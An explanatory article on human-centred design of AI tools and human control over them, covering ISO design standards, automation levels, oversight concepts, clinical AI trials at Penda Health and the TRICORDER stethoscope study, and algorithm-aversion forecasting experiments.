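# Human-centred design of AI tools and human control of digital systems

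## What human-centred design and human control of AI mean

Human-centred design means developing products and computer systems from the needs, tasks and surroundings of the people who use them. Designers study those people at work, build something, watch them use it and change it, usually several times. Designers of AI tools usually also promise that the user will stay in control, a promise with a separate history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where an operator must prevent harm, to the debate over autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's corrections become training data.

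### The design process

The reference text for human-centred design is ISO 9241-210, Part 210 of *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines human-centred design as an approach that aims to make interactive systems more usable by concentrating on their use and applying knowledge from ergonomics, the study of how people and systems interact. Under the standard, a system is usable when particular users in a particular setting can reach their goals accurately and completely, with reasonable time and effort, and with satisfaction. ISO chose the word "human" over "user" so that designers would also consider people whom a system affects even if they never use it.

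The 2019 text is a minor revision of the 2010 edition, and ISO reviewed it and confirmed it as current in 2025. In June 2026, ISO published a companion, Part 222 of *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2026), which organisations can use to assess their own design practice.

ISO divides the work into four activities. Suppose a housing association wants a tool that drafts replies to tenants who report repairs.

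1. The designers establish the context of use, ISO's term for the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their environment, social and organisational as well as physical. They would sit beside the clerks who answer tenants, and might notice that clerks type while talking on the phone and that many messages lack a flat number.
2. They turn needs into requirements and settle conflicts between them. Clerks want speed, but a report of a gas leak has to reach a person at once.
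3. They produce designs, from paper sketches up to working prototypes.
4. They evaluate the designs against the requirements. Clerks try them, specialists inspect them, and after release somebody monitors the tool over the long term.

After a failed test, the team may need to revise the requirements or go back to studying how the clerks work. ISO treats this repetition as unavoidable because people discover many of their needs only when they see a possible solution.

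ISO's definition does not mention control. A team could carry out all four activities properly and still release a tool that nobody can overrule, as long as the clerks in the tests got their work done and were satisfied. Designers have to find out during the design process whether people need control, and over what.

AI makes the fourth activity harder. A test of ordinary software is good evidence about later use because the software will keep behaving much as it did in the test. Tests of AI tools are weaker evidence. Microsoft's *Guidelines for human-AI interaction design* lists failure rates and changes in behaviour from continued learning among the new problems for designers. If the repairs tool runs on a language model, the kind of AI that produces text, it may answer the same message differently on two occasions. Its errors are hard to see, since a draft that promises a repair in the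 wrong number of days reads as smoothly as a correct one. An update from the supplier can also change the tool overnight, after the clerks have learned how it behaves. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of 106 research papers, concludes that people can adapt to errors that follow a pattern but not to random ones.

Testing can also miss rare errors. If one draft in 200 is wrong and twelve clerks try ten drafts each, there is about a 55% chance (0.995^120) that none of the drafts they try is wrong.

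### Levels of automation and the two loops

*Automation* (2003), part of a US Federal Aviation Administration standard, defines automation as a device or system doing by itself what a person used to do. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank divided automation into ten levels. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman reprints their scale in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) to criticise it. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a complete set of options, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. It then informs the person every time at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its own rules call for it at level 9. At level 10 it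 ignores the person.

Spelling correction on a phone keyboard could sit at several of these levels. At level 3, the phone shows a few candidate words above the keys and the typist picks one. At level 5, it shows a single correction and inserts it only if she taps it. At level 6, it inserts the correction when she next presses the space bar, unless she dismisses it first.

A single scale doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At level 5 the phone does all the analysis, and the typist keeps only the final choice. Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes what people do, as well as taking over some of their work. For example, a typist who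 used to spell words now checks the phone's spelling.

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the person's role changes in kind between levels 5 and 6. They call the approval at level 5 a gate and the veto at level 6 a switch. The difference is what happens if the person does nothing. At level 5 the correction is not made, so the typist is a human in the loop, meaning that the output takes effect only after she acts on it. At level 6 the correction goes through, and she is a human on the loop because the system acts by itself while she watches and can intervene. A compulsory signature therefore puts the signer in the loop even if she signs everything unread.

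People on the loop can intervene at different moments. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car whose driver can overrule the route during the journey. Emergency braking happens too fast to overrule, but the driver may be able to set its sensitivity beforehand. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read the records of students' chats with an AI system afterwards and commented on its answers. Their comments could improve later answers, but the students had already read the earlier ones.

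### Whether control and automation can rise together

Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and argues that designers should usually aim for high levels of both. He rejects the ten-level scale's assumption that more automation means less human control. A phone camera, for example, sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands, but its owner can preview the picture and tap to change the focus if it is on the wrong object. He allows exceptions for actions that must happen without anyone's consent, such as inflating an airbag, and for activities people want to do themselves, such as playing the piano.

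His most detailed example is a device that gives pain relief after surgery, in four designs:

- A plain drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation and little control.
- A pump that sets doses from body sensors has more automation and hardly any control, and its sensors cannot measure the pain that the patient feels.
- A hand trigger puts the patient in charge of the dosing, with a lockout of typically six to ten minutes between doses to prevent an overdose.
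- In the design that Shneiderman favours, the patient squeezes the trigger, software chooses a suitable dose from data about the patient and the disease, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of devices.

Shneiderman rates control as high in both trigger designs, which is debatable. The patient with the smarter pump can ask for relief but no longer sets the amount, so she has equal control only if control means getting the result she wants, regardless of who decides the steps. Shneiderman lists objective measures of control as work for future research, so the position of each product on his chart rests on his own judgement.

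A more practical objection is that human control takes attention. A person who can intervene still has to notice when to do so, and this uses up the time that the automation saved. A clerk who spends one minute checking each of 400 drafts spends six hours and forty minutes in total. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people in the loop, who approve each case, start rubber-stamping as the volume grows, and that people on the loop, who monitor the system, become less vigilant. It proposes allocating attention by stakes, with approval for cases above a certain value or involving vulnerable people, and monitoring for the rest. That helps only if somebody can sort the cases correctly beforehand.

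Shneiderman concedes part of this. He lists the loss of skills that people need when automation fails, and the difficulty of "remaining vigilant when user actions become less frequent", among the difficult questions that remain. His camera example avoids the problem because the owner can see and judge the picture immediately, but nobody can judge a diagnosis or a long legal summary that way. His examples show that high automation and high control can coexist in one product, but they come mostly from tasks where checking is easy, and he places complex, poorly understood tasks at the research frontier.

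### The controls that AI products offer

Two sets of guidance from 2019 describe most of the controls in use. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), a Microsoft project, condenses more than 150 recommendations into 18 guidelines, grouped by when they apply: at first use, during interaction, when the system is wrong, and over time. The *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, has six chapters that follow product development, including one on feedback and control. The table matches seven common controls with the closest of the 18 guidelines.

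| Control | What the person does | Nearest guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | Sees the effect of a choice before making it | 16, convey the consequences of user actions |
| Edit | Corrects part of an output | 9, support efficient correction |
| Undo | Reverses something the tool has done | 9, support efficient correction |
| Settings | Fixes in advance what the tool monitors and how it behaves | 17, provide global controls |
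| Approval | Lets a proposed action go ahead | 10, scope services when in doubt (in part) |
| Stop | Dismisses the tool or halts it midway | 8, support efficient dismissal (in part) |
| Rating | Marks an output as good or bad | 15, encourage granular feedback |

Approving an action and stopping a system don't fit the guidelines well. Under guideline 10, a system that is uncertain about the user's goal should ask, and Microsoft's *HAX Design Library*, a collection of design patterns for the guidelines, includes "disambiguate before acting". But asking what a user meant is different from asking permission for an action whose meaning is clear. Guideline 8 covers dismissing an unwanted suggestion, which is easier than stopping a long job partway through.

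The gap probably reflects when the guidelines were written. Zhu and colleagues argue that the older guidelines, written for bounded tasks such as search and recommendation, do not fully cover agents, which are AI systems that use other software to take a series of actions on their own. They propose that users should be able at any point to override an agent (reject or replace what it recommends) or adjust how much it does unprompted. Microsoft presented its 18 guidelines as an aid to discussion rather than a simple checklist, and noted that new capabilities might require more guidelines.

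Ratings have a different weakness. Google PAIR's *Feedback + Control* points out that a button labelled "show more/less of this" may only filter what appears on the screen, without changing the model that produces the recommendations. The chapter recommends telling people what their feedback will do and when. It compares several replies that an app for runners might give, from "Thanks for your feedback", which commits the company to nothing, to a message saying that the recommendations have already changed and inviting the user to look at them.

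A placebo control is a setting that looks as if it works but does not do what it says. The filter button does hide things, so it is not quite a placebo control, but a user who presses it thinking she is teaching the system her taste is mistaken about what she controls.

### Control, oversight and results

User control is a user's ability to set, change, stop or undo what a tool does for that user. Oversight is checking a system's outputs or actions, and correcting or stopping them, to protect the user or other people. A reviewer is someone who checks an output or a proposed action before it takes effect. Editing a draft can be user control or oversight. A clerk exercises user control when she rewrites a draft because she dislikes its tone, and oversight when she removes a false promise to a tenant.

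In hospitals, the same person can both use an AI tool and oversee it, and others can share the oversight. In an example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist reads scans with the help of an AI tool, watches for its false alarms and misses, and overrides it when an error puts a patient at risk. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many cases, and a committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, though the officer and the committee may never use it on a scan themselves. Chatbot companies, by contrast, leave much of the checking to their customers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out that these companies warn that the system can make mistakes and recommend that users check important information.

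Writers define "oversight" differently. Baum and Laux reserve the word for people on the loop who can intervene effectively, while *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* treats having a human in the loop as a common approach to oversight. The wider usage is more practical, since the person who approves payments is often the only one who can stop a bad payment. But the narrower usage is a useful warning that people in the process can do little unless they have both the information and the authority to intervene. This matters now that European Union law requires oversight for some AI systems.

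A person can also feel in control of a system without controlling it. Perceived control is how far someone feels able to direct a system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Actual control is how far their choices change what the system does in the way they intended. Measuring it requires changing a setting and comparing the system's behaviour with and without the change. Google PAIR tells designers that people with the right level of control are more likely to trust a system, but a convincing control that does nothing could also produce that trust.

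Actual human control of an AI system does not guarantee a better result, even if the controls work perfectly. Some people reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than their own judgement, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Others show automation bias, following an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

A reviewer's approval rate is the share of all outputs, good and bad, that the reviewer accepts. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous outputs that the reviewer rejects. For example, two clerks each review the same 1,000 drafts, 20 of which are wrong. One rejects exactly those 20, and the other rejects 20 at random. Both have an approval rate of 98%, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second can expect about 2%. A manager who sees only approvals cannot tell the two clerks apart. To compute a catch rate, the manager needs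 an independent way of knowing which drafts were wrong.

Four questions, put to any tool in turn, keep all this in order:

1. What can the person change?
2. Does the change take effect?
3. Can the person tell when it is needed?
4. Does the result improve?

A good household thermostat, another of Shneiderman's examples, does well on each question. The resident can change the target temperature. She hears the heating start and later sees the thermometer rise. She knew she needed to change it because she was cold, and afterwards she is warm. The Boeing 737 MAX failed on the third question. Its designers were so sure of an automatic system called MCAS that they left it out of the manual, and the pilots had no training in switching to manual override.

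The repairs tool lies somewhere between the thermostat and the aircraft. The clerk can change any word of a draft, and the tenant receives the clerk's version. But if the draft contains a deadline the clerk doesn't remember, nothing on the screen prompts her to look it up. The repair records would show whether tenants now get their boilers mended sooner, but she may never see them.

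## Two clinical AI tools and how they fitted daily work

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. In the UK, researchers gave general practices stethoscopes that use AI to screen for heart disease, but most practices ended up using them rarely or not at all. Both tools left every decision to the clinician.

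### How AI Consult checks a visit

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, a clinician with three years of training and a year's supervised internship. The officer types notes into an electronic record as the visit goes on. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe what happens next:

1. The officer finishes a field (the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines) and moves to another part of the record.
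2. That movement sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, with a summary of clinical guidelines and details of Penda's own practice. The officer doesn't have to ask for anything.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason for the colour and a suggested action.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up, which she must acknowledge before she can continue.
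5. She then changes the record, which sets off another check, or leaves it as it is.

The officer is a human in the loop who can override even a red warning by acknowledging it and moving on. A Penda clinician named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) about a child she would normally have sent home. After a prompt from AI Consult, she referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started him on medication.

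### What Penda changed after early use

The first version, released in February 2024, responded only when an officer clicked a button and chose what she wanted feedback on. Officers used it in about 60% of visits, and Penda's reviewers saw many cases in which officers had ignored correct advice.

Some of the advice deserved to be ignored. Penda's quality team audited 100 cases and found no unsafe output. But *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports that physicians who reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 identified actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of the visits. At that rate, the chance of finding none in Penda's 99 usable cases would be about 0.03%, so the two sets of reviewers probably applied different standards. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the visits in the larger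 review, which wasted a lot of good advice but may also have kept some bad advice from reaching patients.

Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically and released the second version in January 2025. Testing with clinicians led to several changes:

- The team had considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back, so the team moved the check to the moment when she leaves a field.
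- Acknowledging one red warning set off a check of the next field, even if the officer was still typing in it, and this could produce a string of pop-ups. Engineers removed that trigger.
- Gaps in the patient's history produced too many red warnings. The team relaxed that threshold but kept missing vital signs at red.
- Without a signal for a clean result, officers sat waiting in case a warning was on its way. The team added the green tick.

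Warnings arrived late only in live clinics, where so many people used the system at once that it slowed down. Penda staff found the fault by watching officers at work, and engineers rewrote the code, which cut the average response time to under three seconds.

Penda measured progress by the share of visits "left in red", meaning the last check in at least one category still came back red. It ran AI Consult silently on visits by officers without access to the tool, so it could calculate the rate for them too. At the start the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so officers who could see the warnings were resolving hardly more of the problems than those who couldn't.

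From March 2025, Penda coached its staff. Experienced colleagues at each clinic gave weekly feedback, and managers sent each officer their left-in-red rate and their rank among peers. Officers who used to write up visits afterwards learned to type during the visit, because a warning about a medicine is of little use once the patient has collected it. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and stayed at 40% among the others.

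The fall can't be credited to coaching alone, because the faster software arrived at about the same time. Managers were also ranking officers on the number that fell, and an officer can clear a red warning either by changing the treatment or by typing more text. There is still some evidence that the colours track the quality of care. Independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits left in red for diagnosis and 21% of those left in green, so an officer who relies on a green tick will still miss some errors.

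Under the coaching, officers could still dismiss any warning, but their managers now counted the ones they left unresolved.

### Fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

Penda evaluated the second version while introducing it. Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, it gave a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The analysis included 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in total, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

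The table gives the relative reduction in errors among clinicians with AI Consult, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Type of error | First month, before coaching | March and April, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

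Korom and colleagues also report that one treatment error was avoided for every 13.9 visits. Together with the 13% reduction, this implies that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, which is a substantial improvement but still a high error rate.

The physician ratings used to identify errors were not very reliable. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They also saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to write more. By the end of the study, notes by officers using it were about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group, so some of the apparent errors may have been gaps in the writing. Visits with AI Consult also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes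 compared with 13.0.

Penda phones patients eight days after a visit. In the group whose clinicians had AI Consult, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. But all 36 clinicians who returned the survey said the tool improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

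A registered trial with more independent researchers followed almost immediately, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, and OpenAI had no role in the analysis. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

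Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0% in the control group. The groups were spread unevenly across clinics (one clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group), so the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician. The adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, that is between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

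So the trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one. The researchers had planned it on the assumption that the tool would halve treatment failure, which was optimistic for clinics where 98% of patients recover without trouble anyway. They estimate that detecting modest differences in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial also opened four days after the earlier rollout ended, so some officers in the control group may already have learned from AI Consult, which may have slightly narrowed the difference between the groups.

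Record quality improved again. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI Consult. But the researchers found no clear difference in whether patients with fever received antibiotics correctly, or in how often officers started treatment for high blood pressure.

The trial also provides the best evidence on how officers used their freedom to disagree. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians examined 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 28% of cases, so it presumably objected to much of the partial compliance too. Officers had full control over the decision and, by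 the panel's standard, often used it badly. The researchers had added no incentives to follow the tool, whereas Penda had done so in its earlier rollout.

### An AI stethoscope in UK general practice

The stethoscope in the TRICORDER trial has electrodes and a microphone. The doctor holds it against the patient's chest for 15 seconds, and software analyses the heart's electrical signal and sound. The software gives a yes-or-no answer for each of three conditions: a weak pumping action that is a common cause of heart failure, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and disease of the heart valves.

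Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomised whole practices, a design known as a cluster-randomised trial. They assigned 96 practices to receive the device with training and 109 to carry on as usual. They then counted new diagnoses of heart failure among all 1.55 million registered patients, whether or not a doctor had examined them with the device. The trial therefore measured the effect of a health service supplying the stethoscope, including to doctors who did not use it.

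The AI-enabled stethoscope made no detectable difference to the rate of new heart failure diagnoses. The rate in practices with the device was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% interval 0.86 to 1.02). Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, reports that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not increase significantly across the practices either.

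The doctors recorded 12,725 examinations, covering at most 1.8% of the patients registered at their practices. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that after 12 months, 70% of the practices had stopped using the device or used it infrequently. Use was also very uneven. Pillay's *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* reports that five practices made 34% of all the recordings.

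That unevenness would have been easy to overlook. Under the trial's protocol, published by Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2025) with the same main title, a mean of fewer than five recordings per practice per month was a reason to intervene. The 12,725 examinations in 96 practices over a year average about 11 per practice per month, well above that threshold, because a few enthusiastic practices raised the mean.

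According to the protocol, making a 15-second recording also required clinicians to install an app on their own phones, pair it with the stethoscopes in their practice, and have a working internet connection and a clean signal. Pillay adds that they had to type the results into the patient's record by hand, and that they ranked a link to the record system above financial incentives as a way to increase use. In *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker told Medcalf that some practices used the device less over time because it added steps to routine care and fitted poorly with their records. The protocol mentioned integration with the record system only as something the team might consider after six months.

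An earlier study of the technology, *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence* (2022), had suggested that upgrading a familiar tool might solve the problem of getting clinicians to keep using a new device. But the stethoscope was the only familiar part, since the app, the pairing and the typing were new.

The results look much better among patients doctors examined with the device. These patients were 2.33 times as likely as similar patients at the control practices to be diagnosed with heart failure (95% interval 1.28 to 4.26), 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease. News reports in 2025 led with these figures before the main result came out.

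The comparison between examined patients and others is weak evidence that the device caused the extra diagnoses. Doctors chose whom to examine, and they are more likely to use a heart-screening device when they already suspect heart trouble. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out that the researchers could link only about half of the examined patients to their records, and that the comparison depends on how well they matched those patients with others. A commenter on his post quotes the paper as saying that the examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease.

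The main result is another reason to doubt that an examination multiplied the chance of a heart failure diagnosis by 2.33. If it did, and if patients who would have been diagnosed anyway had a 5% chance of being examined, diagnoses across the practices would have risen by 6.7% (0.05 × 1.33). The upper limit of the interval for the main result is a 2% rise. The 5% is an assumption, but it is plausible for a group that doctors picked partly for their symptoms, so the true effect of an examination is probably smaller than 2.33.

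More diagnoses are also less of a benefit if they come with many false alarms. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports that two-thirds of the people the device flagged for suspected heart failure were found not to have it after a blood test or scan.

### Did the design make the difference?

Penda's tool ran inside the record that clinicians already had open, and they used it. The stethoscope needed a phone, an app and extra typing, and most practices stopped using it or rarely used it. This difference may well show the value of designing tools around daily work, but the studies don't prove it. Penda randomised access to AI Consult, and the TRICORDER team randomised access to the stethoscope. Neither compared a tool developed closely with its users against a version developed without that collaboration.

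The cases also differ in ways unrelated to the software. Penda could coach its own clinicians every week and show them where they ranked. The TRICORDER team gave each practice one training session and planned to email a nominated clinician every six months. Penda's clinicians might have used the stethoscopes too if Penda had coached them as persistently.

Penda's move from the button to the automatic check is the closest example here of a comparison between a redesigned tool and its earlier version, but the comparison is weak. Penda did not randomise clinicians between the versions, and the 60% use of the first version can't be compared with use of the second, which checks every visit whether or not anyone reads the result. A better measure would be how often clinicians improved their care after advice of the same quality, but Korom and colleagues do not report that for both versions. They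 do cite earlier research that found clinicians follow decision-support advice more often when it appears automatically than when they have to ask for it.

A heart-screening trial in the United States supports the same idea. Pillay describes how its AI read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and put an alert into the patient's record recommending a heart scan. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives the results for 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients. Doctors diagnosed a weak pumping action in 2.1% of patients with the AI and 1.6% without it. The contrast with TRICORDER is striking, but again integration was not the only difference. Doctors did not have to decide to use a new device, and the trial followed a much smaller group than all the patients registered at a practice, which made any benefit easier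 to detect.

Studies of user-centred projects often measure use and satisfaction rather than patient outcomes. In *User-Centered Delivery of AI-Powered Health Care Technologies in Clinical Settings*, researchers followed the introduction of an AI search tool for patient records over five months. After three months, 93% of users had adopted it, and satisfaction rose. Adoption and satisfaction are reasonable goals for a search tool. At Penda, clinicians were enthusiastic and their records improved, but a trial of more than 9,000 patients did not show that patients recovered more often.

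Penda is in a good position to run the missing experiment. It could randomly give some officers the old button and others the automatic check, with the same model and coaching for both. Physicians who don't know which version each officer used could then judge the care. That would show whether the redesign improved clinicians' decisions, but showing an effect on patients' health would take a far larger trial.

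## Forecasts that people are allowed to adjust

Physicians judged that Penda's clinical officers often made poor use of their freedom to override warnings. But people may refuse to use a tool at all if they can't override it. Psychologists have tested a compromise in which people accept a model's forecasts but can adjust them slightly.

The experiments followed earlier work on algorithm aversion by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. They found that most people were happy to rely on an algorithm when they knew nothing about its record. After seeing it make mistakes, many more preferred human forecasts, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

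### Three forecasting experiments

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict the national percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a standardised maths test. Participants saw the same nine facts about each student that a statistical model used. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants earned a $5 bonus if their own forecasts were off by at most 5 percentiles on average, and $1 less for each further 5 percentiles of error.

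The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. In three of them, people chose before they started whether to use the model or their own judgement for all 20 students. These three groups differed in how much people who chose the model could change its forecasts. People in the fourth group made no such choice, but saw the model's forecast for each student and could submit any number.

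A second experiment, with 816 people online, tested tighter limits. The table shows how many people chose the model.

| Changes allowed | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Replace 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Move each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Move each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |

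In both experiments, the groups that could adjust the model's forecasts had smaller errors and earned larger bonuses than the group that could not. They did better because more of them used the model, and people who relied on their own judgement tended to do badly in every group. The people who could adjust freely also did better than the group that could not adjust at all. They moved the model's forecasts by about 8 percentiles on average, and seeing its forecast first seems to have kept them from making very large errors.

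A third experiment measured satisfaction. The researchers assigned 818 people to a method for the first ten forecasts. Half had to accept the model's forecasts, a quarter could move them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could change them freely. Participants rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale before learning their results. Those who could change the forecasts were more satisfied, and limiting the changes made no detectable difference.

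Their changes did not improve the forecasts. The people who had to accept the model's forecasts were the least satisfied, but they had significantly smaller errors than those who could adjust freely. They also had slightly smaller errors than those with the 10-percentile limit, though that difference could be due to chance.

Participants then chose a method for ten more forecasts. Those who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, about the same as those who used them unchanged (18.2). The error was 20.3 for people who adjusted freely and 24.5 for people who ignored the model. More careful people may have preferred certain methods, which weakens these comparisons. But the researchers had randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or free adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better.

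People who could adjust the model in the first round were also more willing to use it unchanged in the second (30%, compared with 12% of those forced to accept it). Adjusting the model may have improved their opinion of it. Alternatively, the people forced to accept it may not yet have discovered how poor their own forecasts would be, because they had not made any.

### How little control was enough

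About as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by up to 10. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the forecast but cared little about the amount. They inferred this from people's choices and did not measure how much control people felt they had.

The model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, so even moving every forecast the full 2 percentiles allowed in the right direction would only reduce the average error to 15.5. People with this limit moved the forecasts by 1.33 percentiles on average. Their adjustments did take effect, so this was not a placebo control, but it gave them almost no influence over the result.

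Letting people adjust the model's forecasts still improved overall accuracy. A rough estimate can be made by combining the errors from the third experiment with the choices from the first. If 32% of people use the model unchanged and the rest use their own judgement, the average error is about 22.5 percentiles. If 76% use the model with limited adjustments, it is about 19.5. Almost all of the improvement comes from people switching to the model. An organisation that could apply the model to every case without asking anyone would have an average error of about 18.2, and allowing adjustments would barely reduce it.

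The appeal of adjustment is not specific to algorithms, since being allowed to adjust forecasts also made people more willing to accept those of another person. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues described either an algorithm or a previous participant as being off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Allowing changes of up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person from 21% to 41%.

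Designers can persuade people to accept a good model they would otherwise reject by letting them adjust its forecasts slightly, but this might also persuade people to accept a bad model. The experiments did not test a model that forecast worse than its users, and Dietvorst and colleagues caution that people may refuse a much less accurate algorithm. Still, high acceptance and satisfaction are poor evidence that users have much influence over a tool.

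### Replications and related experiments

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a different task in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*. They asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, using the weather, the time and the type of day. Average demand was 190 bicycles an hour, and the model's forecasts were off by an average of 80. Some participants could only accept or reject the forecasts, some could adjust them by up to 50 bicycles, and some could change them freely. About half of each group also saw graphs showing how each factor affected the forecast.

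Allowing adjustments again made people significantly more willing to choose the model. The graphs had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But only 180 participants faced the choice, because the others could adjust freely. With so few, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the graphs.

Bohlen and colleagues also found that 68 participants forecast better than the model, and 67 of them had access to its predictions. The researchers take this as a sign that people can find and correct a model's weaknesses. Some participants probably did, but luck may explain part of the result, because a person who makes small random changes to good forecasts will sometimes improve them over only 20 attempts.

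The timing of the control seems to matter too. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, another replication, compared letting people change an algorithm's results with letting them influence its design beforehand. Aversion fell significantly when people could change the results by a few per cent, but influence over the design had little effect. People may therefore accept a tool more readily if they can edit its output than if they can choose its settings in advance.

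Aversion is also not universal. Roughly 75% of studies find it, according to an essay in the medical journal JAMA cited in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). However, two of the essay's four authors have business interests in medical AI. Other experiments have found the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to equivalent advice from a person.

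*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, avoids this dispute by testing only whether a different score would change the decision about the same applicant. This measures the algorithm's influence, but finding out whether overrides help would also require knowing whether the algorithm or the expert was right.

### The arithmetic of overrides

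Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and a person overrides it in 20 of the 100. With only two possible answers, every override either corrects an error or spoils a right answer. If 12 overrides correct errors and 8 spoil right answers, 84 of the final answers are right (80 + 12 − 8). If 8 correct errors and 12 spoil right answers, 76 are right.

The approval rate is 80% in both cases, but the catch rate is 60% in the first (12 of the model's 20 errors) and 40% in the second.

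Even the person who lowers accuracy to 76 is much better than chance at finding errors. Someone who picked 20 cases at random would correct about 4 errors and spoil about 16 right answers, which would lower accuracy to 68. Half of the overrides must correct errors just to keep accuracy at 80, although only a fifth of the model's answers are wrong. If the model were right in 95 of 100 cases, half of the overrides would still have to correct errors, but only one answer in twenty would be wrong. As a model improves, a person therefore needs to be better at recognising its mistakes for overrides to help.

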